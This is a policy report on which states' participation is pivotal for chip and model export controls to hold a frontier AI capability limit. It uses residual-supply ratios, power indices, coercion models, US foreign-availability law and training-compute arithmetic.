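# Which states must take part for chip and model controls to restrain frontier AI

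## What it means for a state's participation to be pivotal

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose artificial intelligence at a given date. Developers train it by running huge amounts of text, images and other data through specialised chips. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, the computing power ("compute") used for this training has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. Only a few countries have what the work requires. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, and most of the chips are made in a handful of other places.

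Some researchers want governments to be able to stop frontier AI from passing a capability limit. Barnett (2026), writing in *The Closing Window* for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours a halt, cites danger to national security and possibly to humanity as a whole. The limit can be an ability that no model may have, or a more easily measured proxy, such as the amount of computation used in training. The states that try to hold the limit form a coalition. It is unlikely to include every state, so its organisers need to know which states' absence would defeat it.

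### From chip design to released model

NVIDIA, the leading American designer of AI chips, owns no chip factories, and its annual filing of February 2026 lists the firms that do the manufacturing. TSMC of Taiwan and Samsung of South Korea print the circuits onto silicon wafers. For the most advanced circuits, TSMC relies on extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, which prints with light of very short wavelength, and only the Dutch firm ASML builds the machines. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply memory. Leading AI chips use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the processor and delivers data fast enough that the processor doesn't sit idle. Packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit, and contract manufacturers such as Taiwan's Hon Hai assemble and test the finished product.

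The chips then go into a data centre, where developers use them to train the model. During pre-training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Post-training adapts the model to particular tasks and takes less compute but more human labour. The developer can then release the model by keeping its parameters (the "weights", the numbers that training sets) private and letting customers use it over the internet, or by publishing them as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run.

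Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Barnett estimates that a model that needs 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a cluster of only a few, and that the weights of the largest open models come to about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A developer also cannot prove to a suspicious rival that it has deleted a model, because ordinary training leaves copies of the weights across many chips. A coalition therefore has its best chance of restraining a dangerous model before it exists, and most of the controls have to apply then, while the work still needs a building full of hardware.

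### What the controls act on, and why compute

Chip controls are rules on making, selling, locating or remotely using AI chips and the machines that make them. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control office, issued the newest in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes three ways a Chinese company that could not lawfully buy advanced chips could get their computing power before this rule. It could rent time on chips in a foreign data centre, have chips diverted through a third country, or design its own and pay a foreign factory to make them. The rule tightens restrictions on all three. To restrict renting, it requires a licence for chips bound for any foreign data centre that gives companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries access to more computing power than about 758 Nvidia H100 chips provide.

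Model controls are rules on training, releasing, exporting or giving access to AI models. In January 2025, the United States issued one that required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 or more arithmetic operations (FLOP), a measure of the size of a training run (Wiley Rein, *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework For AI*, 2025). BIS later announced that it would not enforce the wider rule containing this requirement, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinds that wider rule (National Law Review, *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*, 2026).

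In practice the two kinds of control overlap. A cap on the size of training runs is formally a model control, but inspectors would enforce it by finding chips and checking what they are being used for. The November rule also combines the two. It requires a licence when someone uses remote access to train models for the restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

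*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) gives the standard argument for governing AI through hardware. Large clusters are detectable because they use so much power. One with 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. Chips are excludable, since whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and a chip busy with one user's work cannot do another's. Chips can also be counted, their performance can be measured, and few firms make them. Algorithms and data mostly lack these properties because anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are published. The US government tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Skilled researchers are scarcer, but their talent is hard to measure, and civil liberties rightly limit how far a government may control them.

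Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the chip trade with the nuclear trade. Each of the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. The UN Scientific Advisory Board concludes that with so few producers, a verification system needs fewer players to agree.

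This case for focusing on compute is good, but it weakens over time. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given ability level falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. The *International AI Safety Report* adds that spreading training over several sites reduces the need for one large cluster. It also says that distillation, which means training a model on a stronger one's outputs, spreads abilities cheaply. Because distillation needs a stronger model, it threatens a capability limit mainly after somebody has crossed it. Sastry and colleagues also concede that a state might hide a data centre underground, and that some narrow models could be dangerous with little compute.

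### Mutual restraint and denial

Discussions of "restraining AI" often conflate two aims that need different partners. In mutual restraint, the leading powers stop themselves as well as everyone else. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of this kind, led by the United States and China, with each allowed to check on the other. In denial, one group holds back a rival while continuing its own AI development.

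The United States currently follows a policy of denial. After his September 2026 summit with Xi Jinping, President Trump said that the country was "not going to be putting on brakes" and meant to keep its lead, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The two governments agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents and on further talks, but the specialists in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected those talks to produce incident notification at most, not comprehensive governance of AI.

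Denial and mutual restraint use the same tools, which is probably why people confuse them. Even when denial works perfectly, the best models in the world keep improving, and only one country loses access to them or to the means of making them. Denial needs suppliers to refuse to sell and hosts to refuse to rent, and a single defector among them may be enough to undo it. Mutual restraint depends first on the rival's consent, which denial does not need. Suppliers still matter under mutual restraint, but their role is to report where new chips go and to keep them from third parties who might otherwise catch up.

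Real proposals tend to combine the aims. Scher and colleagues propose a coalition whose members restrain their own AI development and use export controls, sanctions and, if needed, disruption against states outside it. Belfield proposes that only countries with internationally certified AI regulation be allowed to import the best chips, while the United States and its allies run a joint frontier project. Under his plan, the insiders keep building under supervision.

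Whether denial today makes mutual restraint easier later is disputed. Barnett recommends export controls on chipmaking machines because they keep production in few hands, where it is easy to monitor. NVIDIA complains in its filing that losing China's data-centre market has helped competitors build up their own customers and developers. The company has sales at stake, which is a reason to give its account less weight. But Sastry and colleagues also count decoupling among the risks of such controls, and a China with a complete supply chain of its own would be harder to monitor and impossible to cut off. Controls on machines may well make later restraint easier while controls on chips make it harder.

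### Pivotal states and their roles

A state is pivotal when the coalition holds the limit with it but fails without it. A state can matter in three roles, and some states play more than one.

A developer state has companies or agencies that could exceed the limit themselves. China is the obvious example from an American point of view. If such a state stays out, it can build models that break the limit, and the coalition wants it not to build them.

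A supplier state controls an input to advanced AI chips, as the Netherlands does through ASML. The Netherlands matters even if it never trains a frontier model, because ASML's machines could equip someone who will. The coalition wants it to refuse certain sales, or at least report them.

Host states have large numbers of chips in their territory or passing through their ports. Malaysia became one in the early 2020s. As the United States tightened limits on chip sales to China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, and data centres in the region rented compute to Chinese customers. A coalition wants a host to know who is using the chips and to let inspectors check them.

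Being pivotal is different from being important. The coalition can do without a country that has a large economy, good universities and millions of AI users if that country has no developer able to reach the limit, hosts few chips and sells nothing that others can't replace. The Netherlands is small and has no developer near the frontier, but a denial effort that depends on EUV machines fails if the Dutch sell them.

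Duplication can also strip an important state of its pivotal position. To cut off an input, a coalition needs every state that can supply it, but it needs to cut off only one input that the target cannot do without. Take memory. The United States cannot deny anyone HBM alone while South Korean firms go on selling it, so South Korea looks pivotal. Now suppose that a ban on EUV machines were already enough to keep the target from making the chips it needs. South Korea's refusal would then change nothing, however much memory it makes. (Whether any single ban is enough in fact is an empirical matter.)

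If two states outside the coalition could each exceed the limit, neither is pivotal by itself, because recruiting one leaves the other free to exceed it. The coalition needs both, so counting pivotal states one at a time can underestimate how many must join.

### What every answer depends on

Whether a state's participation is pivotal depends on the limit being imposed, how long it must last, which states are already in the coalition, and what can be done about those that refuse to join.

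The lower the limit on training compute, the more developers can exceed it and the more states have to take part. The draft by Scher and colleagues forbids training runs above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the American rule of January 2025. By their figures, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which is over the draft's limit but far below the American threshold. A low limit on cluster size also brings in states that host chips. The same draft requires monitoring of any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents (a measure that expresses different chips as a number of H100s). A cluster of that size cost about $500,000 in 2025, which buyers in a great many countries could afford.

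Whether a state is pivotal depends just as much on how long the limit must hold. Scher and colleagues guess that the nearest Chinese company would catch up around six months into an American pause, and that a US–China agreement without global enforcement would last a couple of years before the next developer caught up. If they are right, China is pivotal to a one-year limit at today's American frontier, and no third state is. For a ten-year limit, China would still be necessary, but other states would have to take part too. President Trump put the American lead over China at a year or more, which is also an estimate rather than a measurement. If he is right, the United States could maintain the one-year limit by itself.

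Falling compute needs also bring more states within reach of the limit. A task that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take 10^24 in a little over four years at Barnett's slower rate, or in a little over one year at the faster rate.

Whether a state's participation is pivotal also depends on which states have already joined. Malaysia's participation would do little for mutual restraint if China stayed out and trained models at home. If both China and the United States had joined, it might do a lot, because a third party would have to look for compute elsewhere, possibly in Malaysia. Barnett thinks the United States and China could each bring in their allies once both had joined, but expects this to get harder if AI development spreads or if more states align with neither power.

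Finally, a coalition can sometimes do without a state's consent because it can compel the state or its companies. The main US instrument is the foreign direct product rule, which extends US export licensing to goods made abroad with US technology. BIS's *News and Updates* reports that in June 2026 the German firm Bosch agreed to pay about $36 million for shipping foreign-made sensors and software to the Chinese company Huawei without a licence. The US did not need Germany to join any agreement, but the shipments had gone on for four years and Bosch reported them itself. The case is therefore better evidence that the US can punish violations than that it can prevent them.

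The November 2026 rule goes further by placing duties on data-centre operators outside the United States. Its legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had earlier advised that providing computing capacity as a service fell outside its rules, and had backed a bill to give it authority over such services. The United States can also offer other states incentives to take part instead of compelling them. In July 2026 BIS allowed the government of the United Arab Emirates and certain companies to receive AI chips in the country without licences, under a framework that includes Emirati investment in American data centres.

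Barnett thinks diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might be enough to manage a few states that refuse to comply, unless they hold enough untracked chips for a large training run. A state that can compel others to comply is also harder to replace. For example, a coalition that relies on the US foreign direct product rule to keep outsiders in line needs the United States as a member.

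## Formal tests of whether a state is needed

Testing whether a coalition needs a state means comparing the outcome when the state takes part with the outcome when it stays out. Analysts can't run that experiment on real countries, so they use a formula or a rule. Electricity regulators, game theorists, trade economists and export-control lawyers have each written one for their own purposes. These tests sometimes give different results for the same state, mostly because they measure slightly different things.

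### What is left without the state

An electricity grid has a hard threshold. *The Model of Pivotal Oligopoly Applied to Electricity Markets* (Perekhodtsev, Lave and Blumsack, 2002) points out that if demand exceeds supply, the system fails and nobody gets power. A capability limit also has a threshold, since a developer either can or cannot gather enough computing power to exceed the limit in the time available.

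Regulators used to judge an electricity company's hold over prices by its market share. Sheffrin (2002), in *Predicting Market Power Using the Residual Supply Index*, writing for California's grid operator, argues that this is a poor guide, because a company with under 20% of the market can still push prices up when supplies are tight. It is better to ask whether the other companies could meet demand without it. If they couldn't, the company is a pivotal supplier. The California operator's residual supply index turns this yes-or-no test into a ratio:

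residual supply index = (total supply − largest seller's supply) ÷ total demand

The seller's supply excludes power it has already contracted to deliver, since it can't withhold that. In California's peak hour of 2001, sellers had 47,155 megawatts available, demand was 45,197 and the largest seller had 3,683. The other sellers could meet only 96% of demand, so a company with less than 8% of the supply could have left the grid short.

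The version for states that follows is this report's own adaptation, and it has no track record:

outside ratio = computing power outside the coalition ÷ computing power needed to pass the limit

The coalition holds the limit if the ratio is below 1. A state is pivotal if the ratio is below 1 when it joins and at least 1 when it stays out. Both conditions are needed. In California's peak hour of 2000, demand exceeded supply even with every company selling. The index was therefore very low (0.86), but no single company's decision could have closed the gap.

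Suppose that passing a limit takes 100,000 chips, and that three states outside the coalition have 70,000, 40,000 and 20,000. Together they have 130,000, a ratio of 1.3. If the state with 70,000 joins, the ratio falls to 0.6, and if the state with 40,000 joins instead, it falls to 0.9, so either would be enough. If only the state with 20,000 joins, the ratio falls to 1.1, and the other two still have enough chips between them to pass the limit.

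This example assumes that the outsiders would pool their chips. If they don't trust each other enough to do that, the relevant figure is the largest single stock, which gives a ratio of 0.7, and the coalition needs none of the three. Sheffrin concedes a similar weakness in the original index, which ignores congestion on the power lines inside a region. For states, it makes sense to calculate both figures and treat them as bounds, and to count only the chips that outsiders control, not all the chips on their soil, just as the electricity index leaves out power under contract. A data centre that a coalition member's company owns and monitors in a non-member state isn't fully available to that state, at least until the state seizes it.

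A ratio slightly below 1 leaves a coalition too little margin. Sheffrin suggested that an electricity market should have an index above 110% in at least 95% of hours, and *Predicting market power in wholesale electricity markets* (Newbery 2008) reports that most market monitors use the 110% figure. A coalition would instead want a ratio well below 1, because hidden chips raise the true ratio and better algorithms reduce the computing power a developer needs. Suppose that outsiders now have a tenth of the computing power they need, that their stock doubles every year, and that the requirement falls by a factor of three each year, the slower of the rates Barnett cites. The ratio then grows sixfold a year and passes 1 after about 15 months.

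The index also misses groups of firms that are pivotal only together. Perekhodtsev and colleagues model a market with eight equal generators, each able to supply one unit. If demand is 7.5 units, any one of them can cause a shortage by holding back. If demand is 6.5, it takes two. Even without colluding, each firm gains by sometimes bidding high in case another does the same, and prices can stay well above cost when it takes two, three or even four firms to cause a shortage. Perekhodtsev and colleagues therefore propose reporting the smallest number of firms that are pivotal together.

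The same count helps when two outsiders could each exceed the limit alone, so that neither is pivotal by itself. If they have 150,000 and 120,000 chips, and exceeding the limit takes 100,000, the smallest group whose joining would hold the limit has two members. The coalition's organisers therefore need both to join.

The index's reliability is debatable even in electricity markets, where it originated. Sheffrin found that it tracked the gap between price and cost in California's summer peak hours of 2000. Newbery reports that in Germany the consultancy London Economics found a statistically strong link, but one that explained only about 2% of the variation in the gap. He concludes that the index works best when there is one dominant supplier. Part of the problem is that the index measures whether a supplier can cause a shortage, not whether it wants to. The adapted version has the same defect,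 because it counts a state with plenty of chips as a threat even if that state has no intention of building a frontier model.

### Stages of supply

The same ratio also works for a single input. For a ban on memory, it is the amount that states outside the ban could sell to the target, plus what the target makes itself, divided by what the target needs. The ban works if the ratio is below 1. Every supplier that could fill the gap at a given stage therefore has to join, but closing one stage is enough.

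A hypothetical target must make its own AI chips, which requires three imports. Only the Netherlands sells the lithography machines, only Japan sells a certain chemical, and South Korea and the United States both sell the memory. The Netherlands or Japan could stop the target alone, and South Korea and the United States could stop it together. The Netherlands and Japan are therefore each sufficient, but no state is necessary, because the others could still stop the target without it. If the Netherlands and Japan both decide to sell, South Korea and the United States each become necessary, even though their own industries have not changed.

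This is encouraging for anyone organising a denial effort, but the argument has two important limits.

A test of whether a state is needed applies to one route to computing power at a time, and a target usually has several. A Dutch refusal to sell chipmaking machines to China does not stop a Chinese company from buying finished chips made in Taiwan on machines already there, or from renting chips in Malaysia. The coalition has to close every route, but it needs to close each one at only one point. Dutch participation might be enough to block chip production in China but make no difference to renting, and to block that the coalition needs the states that host the chips.

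A ban on chips stops new supplies almost at once, but a ban on chipmaking machines takes longer to have an effect because the target can keep using the machines it has. A supplier state that is sufficient for a ten-year limit may therefore be no help with a one-year limit.

The controls succeed exactly when each developer state either restrains itself or cannot get the computing power it would need because the coalition has closed every route to it. Each additional developer state therefore gives the coalition another way to fail, whereas each additional supply stage gives it another chance to block a route. If three supply stages each have an even and independent chance of staying closed, at least one stays closed with probability 7/8. If three developer states each have an even and independent chance of keeping a promise, all three keep it with probability 1/8.

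The first of those figures is too optimistic because the United States is pressing most of the supplier states at once. If Washington changed its policy, several stages might open together.

### Power indices

Game theorists can turn a rule about who must join into a number for each state. The best-known method is the index that Lloyd Shapley and Martin Shubik published in 1954 to measure the power of committee members. The calculation covers every order in which the members could join one at a time. In each order, one member turns a losing coalition into a winning one, and a member's index is the share of orders in which it does so. John Banzhaf's 1965 index instead counts, for each member, the winning coalitions that would lose if that member left, regardless of the order in which members joined.

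In an invented game, restraint holds if the United States and China both join, along with at least one of the Netherlands and South Korea. This could represent mutual restraint between the two powers, with a supplier needed to keep third parties from catching up.

Four states can join in 24 orders. The Netherlands completes the coalition only if the United States and China have already joined and South Korea hasn't. This happens in the two orders where the Netherlands joins third and South Korea last, so the Netherlands has a Shapley-Shubik index of 2/24, or 1/12. South Korea's index is the same. The United States and China each complete the coalition in 10 of the other 20 orders, which gives each of them an index of 5/12.

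Banzhaf's index is based on how many winning coalitions each state is critical to. There are three winning coalitions here: the United States and China with the Netherlands, the United States and China with South Korea, and all four states. The United States and China are critical to all three. The two suppliers, the Netherlands and South Korea, are each critical only to the coalition that lacks the other. That makes eight critical positions in total.

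If the United States can compel both suppliers once it has joined, for instance through its foreign direct product rule, restraint holds whenever the United States and China agree. The two indices then give the same result.

| State | Shapley-Shubik | Banzhaf | Either index, if the US can compel suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 5/12 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| China | 5/12 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| Netherlands | 1/12 | 1/8 | 0 |
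| South Korea | 1/12 | 1/8 | 0 |

The zeros mean only that Dutch and South Korean consent no longer matters. A coalition would be making a serious mistake if it concluded that Dutch machines and South Korean memory no longer matter either. China's share also rises because fewer states now share a fixed total, though China has gained no new ability.

Neither index tests whether a state is necessary. The Netherlands, for example, has a positive index but isn't necessary. The United States and China are necessary in this game because every winning coalition includes both, which is clear without any calculation.

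The Shapley-Shubik index also assumes that all orders of joining are equally likely, which is implausible for these four states. Suppose the United States always joins first, its allies the Netherlands and South Korea follow, and China joins last. China then completes the coalition, so its index is 1 and everyone else's is 0. If China and the United States instead always join before the two suppliers, the Netherlands and South Korea get 1/2 each, and China and the United States get 0. The United States has an index of 0 in both cases, even though the rule of the game is the same and the United States is indispensable.

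Banzhaf's index has a similar problem, because it effectively assumes that each state independently has a 50% chance of joining. Estimates of each state's actual chance can be used instead. If both powers have joined and South Korea has a 90% chance of joining, the Dutch decision has a 10% chance of settling the outcome. That rises to 50% if South Korea's chance of joining is 50%. If the estimates are good, these figures are more useful than 1/12 to a diplomat choosing which capital to visit next.

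A more basic weakness is that the fractions depend on a rule the analyst writes. If one supplier turns out not to be enough, or if a third developer state can pass the limit, all the fractions are wrong, and the calculation will not show the error.

### Coercive power as the target's loss

In practice, the United States' power to compel the Dutch is a matter of degree, though the game above treats it as all or nothing. *A Framework for Geoeconomics* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) proposes a way to measure such power. In its model, a dominant country has no legal authority over foreign companies and governments, so they comply only if complying would harm them less than losing what it supplies. The country can therefore demand no more of them than they would lose by being cut off. It can raise that loss by making joint threats, such as withholding both semiconductors and access to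 the dollar system.

*A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) measures a dominant country's power over another country as the logarithm of the profit the other country's producers make with all their inputs, minus the logarithm of the profit they would make without the inputs the dominant country controls. The second profit is calculated after the producers have switched to the best substitutes they can find.

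Much depends on how far a cut-off raises the price of foreign supplies. In the simplest case, the elasticity of substitution between foreign suppliers is constant and greater than 1. (The elasticity measures how easily buyers can replace one supplier's product with another's, and a higher figure means that it's easier.) The loss, measured as the rise in the logarithm of that price, is then

loss = −ln(1 − share controlled) ÷ (elasticity − 1)

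At an elasticity of 2, the loss is 4.6 if the dominant country controls 99% of foreign supply, 2.3 if it controls 90% and 0.7 if it controls 50%. These losses correspond to the price rising a hundredfold, tenfold and twofold. The calculation matches the expression in the paper but is only one component of the paper's full measure, which also accounts for home production and how much the target spends on the input.

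The table shows how many times higher the price becomes at that elasticity and at the two Clayton and colleagues use in their estimates, 1.78 for financial services and 6 for everything else.

| Share of foreign supply cut off | Elasticity 1.78 | Elasticity 2 | Elasticity 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 370 times | 100 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 19 times | 10 times | 1.6 times |
| 50% | 2.4 times | 2 times | 1.15 times |

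The last few percentage points of control add far more to the loss than the first fifty. At an elasticity of 2, going from nothing to 50% adds 0.7, while going from 90% to 99% adds 2.3. A small supplier that joins late can therefore matter more to a coalition than a large one that joined early. Clayton and colleagues argue, for example, that American power would rise considerably if the United States could bring countries like Singapore into its financial coalition.

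A small supplier outside the coalition can therefore greatly weaken the coalition's power. The paper finds that a small or medium-sized economy can withstand much of the coercion the American-led coalition could exert if an alternative supplier has 10% of the market. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World* (Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger, 2026) adds that a rival supplier's growth from 1% to 10% of the market reduces the dominant country's power more than the rival's later growth does.

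In a policy brief, Clayton, Coppola and colleagues estimate that the American-led coalition's share of Russia's imported financial services fell from 94% to 84% before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine, and that the coalition's financial power over Russia roughly halved. The simple formula gives a fall of only about a third, whatever the elasticity, so other parts of the full model must account for the rest. Sheffrin's electricity figures also suggest that a modest change in supply can have a large effect. In 2000, each of California's five main suppliers had an index below 110% in about a fifth of all hours. Adding 5,050 megawatts of capacity, roughly a tenth of peak supply, would have reduced this to about a twentieth of all hours.

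These results suggest that a coalition should worry about a supplier with a tenth of the market almost as much as about one with half, though several things weaken this conclusion for AI chips.

Home production matters most. Suppose a target spends half its budget for an input on domestic supplies, and can replace foreign supplies with domestic ones as easily as it replaces one foreign supplier with another, with an elasticity of 2. Cutting off 90% of its imports then multiplies the average price it pays by about 1.8, and cutting off 99% multiplies it by about 2.0, so the jump between the two almost disappears. Clayton and colleagues acknowledge that a dominant country has less power over large countries that make a lot for themselves. China is the obvious example, and the most important target here.

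The model also measures losses in profit, but a government that regards frontier AI as a matter of national survival may accept a loss that no company would, and keep buying at ten times the price. The estimates assume that the target is too small to affect world prices, which doesn't fit China well. The share controlled isn't fixed, because pressure gives the target a reason to find other suppliers. Clayton and colleagues found that Chinese firms responded to American semiconductor controls by doing more research and development at home.

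In the model, as the elasticity of substitution between inputs falls towards 1, controlling even a tiny share of the inputs becomes equivalent to controlling all of them, because production stops if any one of them is missing. This roughly describes separate supply stages such as lithography machines and memory, neither of which can replace the other. Memory makers are close substitutes for one another, so the elasticity between them is high and a coalition needs nearly all of them.

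### Foreign availability in US law

The US Export Administration Act, as Congress amended it in 1988, contained a version of this test. According to the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991), it allowed the United States to keep a unilateral national security control only on items with no foreign availability. The idea is that a control achieves nothing if the target can buy the same thing elsewhere.

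The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, Part 768 of the export regulations, sets out four criteria for foreign availability, all of which an item must meet. The item must be available in fact, meaning that the target country makes it or can get it from a third country. It must also come from a non-US source, be available in sufficient quantity to make the US control ineffective, and be of comparable quality, judged by factors such as function, performance and service life. Evidence can include sales receipts, photographs, shipping documents and eyewitness reports of the item in use.

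BIS applied the test to chipmaking equipment in 2015. According to a notice in the Federal Register (2015), an industry association had argued the previous July that China could already get plasma etching tools, which cut patterns into wafers, from a Chinese producer. Officials visited the producer and a Chinese chip factory using one of its tools. They found that the tools met all four criteria, and BIS proposed removing them from the Wassenaar Arrangement's list, which many countries use to coordinate export controls. Under the residual supply test, enough supply remained without the United States that American participation no longer made a difference.

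After such a finding, the President can keep the control in place for national security reasons, but the government must then negotiate with the country that supplies the alternative. The government has six months, which the President can extend by up to twelve more. If the talks fail to end the foreign supply, BIS has to drop the licence requirement. In effect, the United States needs that country's cooperation to keep the control beyond the deadline. Negotiation is no use when the supplier is the control's target, as it was with the etching tools.

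The procedure may no longer have much force. Part 768 cites the 1979 Act as its authority, but Congress repealed most of that Act in 2018, according to notes in the U.S. Code. The law that replaced it says only that unilateral controls on widely available items are "less effective" and that the government should limit their use. Part 768 also appears outdated, since in June 2026 its list of "controlled countries" still included Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, which joined NATO in 2004.

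The chip rules also contain a looser test. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials review some licence applications case by case if a foreign-made item outside the licence requirement "performs the same function". That provision doesn't mention quantity or comparable quality. The same rule made it possible to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Its official explanation doesn't rely on foreign availability, but the argument seems to have influenced the decision informally. *White House U-turn on Nvidia H200 AI accelerator exports* (Tom's Hardware), citing Bloomberg, reports that American officials had concluded that Huawei could make a few million of its Ascend 910C chips in 2026.

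As a test for AI controls, foreign availability has two weaknesses besides its uncertain legal standing. For countries such as China, Part 768 defines a sufficient quantity as enough to meet the country's military needs, which may be far more or far less than a developer needs to exceed a capability limit. It also treats quality and quantity as separate criteria, although a buyer can partly make up for worse AI chips by using more of them. Inferior foreign chips could therefore fail the quality criterion and still provide enough computing power to defeat the control.

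Like the residual supply index, the test is only as accurate as the estimate of what other suppliers can make. In the Huawei case, the officials' figure was a few million chips, but the company was reportedly preparing to make 600,000 that year. An American refusal to sell would matter much more if the lower figure was right.

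## From a capability limit to a number of chips

For a limit on training compute, simple arithmetic gives a rough idea of how many states could exceed it. An H100 can perform just under 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers, a common format for training. Chips spend much of a real run waiting for data or for one another, so a developer might get 40% of that, or about 4 × 10^14 FLOP a second. The number of chips is then

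chips needed = training compute ÷ (4 × 10^14 × length of the run in seconds)

A thousand H100s reach 10^24 FLOP in 29 days. The table extends this calculation to higher limits and longer runs. The costs in its last column use Scher and colleagues' 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s and exclude buildings, electricity and staff.

| Training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 29 days | H100s for 90 days | H100s for a year | Price of chips for the 90-day run |
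|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 320 | 80 | $10 million |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 3,200 | 800 | $100 million |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 32,000 | 8,000 | $1 billion |
| 10^27 | 1 million | 320,000 | 80,000 | $10 billion |

Almost any government could find $10 million, but $10 billion is out of reach for most.

A cluster of 758 H100s, the threshold in the American remote-access rule, takes 38 days to reach 10^24 FLOP but more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule therefore makes it hard to rent enough chips in one place for a frontier run, but still lets someone rent enough for a run above the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty.

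A developer who trains for longer needs fewer chips, but a long run locks in the methods known on the day it starts. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of g each year, a developer who wants the best model by a certain date should start the run about 1 ÷ ln(g) years beforehand. That is eleven months if g is 3, and three months if g is 60. Epoch AI uses similar reasoning to estimate the longest run worth making. It finds that longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, and that compute growth could slow after 2027 if runs stop getting longer.

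How many chips a developer needs also depends on the number format. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so a developer who can train in that format needs about half as many chips for the same number of operations. If a treaty limits "FLOP" without naming the format, its parties could disagree by a factor of two about how many chips the limit allows.

### What current models take

Developers rarely publish their training compute, so most figures are estimates by outsiders. Epoch AI estimates that the largest run it knows of, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table compares this estimate with some of Epoch AI's others and two from Scher and colleagues.

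| Model (developer) | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | H100s for 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (DeepSeek) | 4 × 10^24 | 1,300 |
| gpt-oss-120B (OpenAI) | 5 × 10^24 | 1,600 |
| Doubao-pro (ByteDance) | 2.5 × 10^25 | 8,000 |
| Claude Opus 4 (Anthropic) | 1.5 × 10^26 | 48,000 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5 × 10^26 | 160,000 |

Some of these estimates are little better than guesses. Epoch AI labels the Opus 4 figure speculative and gives a range from 5 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26. For another Anthropic model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it based its estimate on comments that training had cost a few tens of millions of dollars, so the estimate spans a ninefold range.

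In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said outsiders had generally overestimated the company's training compute. Most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, according to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, points out that the total includes post-training.

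"Most" leaves room for exceptions. Vladimir Nesov, replying to backslashN, thinks Anthropic's largest models probably took more, and uses 3 × 10^26 as a working figure for Claude Fable 5. He had guessed that the first Opus 4 models took about 50,000 H100s' worth of compute, but halved that after the disclosure. Even careful outsiders can evidently be wrong by a factor of two or more, and an error that large can put a model on the wrong side of a 10^26 threshold.

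A run of 10^26 FLOP needs a small share of the compute that leading developers own or rent. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, about fifty times what the 90-day run needs. But developers also need compute to run experiments and serve customers. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports an estimate by Epoch AI's Josh You that OpenAI had about 500,000 GPUs (the processors used for AI) at the start of 2025. A run of 10^27 FLOP would probably have occupied half of them for three months, which Josh You thought "would be pretty irresponsible".

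A government with one military project and no customers could devote far more of its chips to a single training run, and it could skip many experiments by copying methods that others had already tested. The table is therefore a better guide to what a determined latecomer needs than to what a frontier company needs.

### Why the requirement falls

The evidence from 2026 does little to narrow Barnett's range for the effect of better algorithms, a factor of 3 to 60 a year. Nesov guesses that new training methods made compute about three times as effective during the year. McCandlish attributes much of the recent gain in ability to algorithms and expects progress to speed up as AI takes over more of the research. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index of benchmark results has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before. But that growth reflects all the inputs,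 including more chips, so it can't serve as an estimate of algorithmic progress.

Cheaper chips lower what a government must pay for the operations a model needs, but not the number of operations. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* puts long-run growth in computing power per dollar at about 30% a year. Heffernan's *The 2030 Compute Landscape* cites a newer Epoch AI figure of 49% a year since 2023. If chips improve at the slower of these rates and algorithms at Barnett's slowest rate, an ability that takes $1 billion of chips today would take about $66 million of chips in two years. Demand can interrupt the trend toward cheaper computing. Rental prices for AI chips rose by about 30% in the early months of 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to heavy buying by OpenAI and Anthropic.

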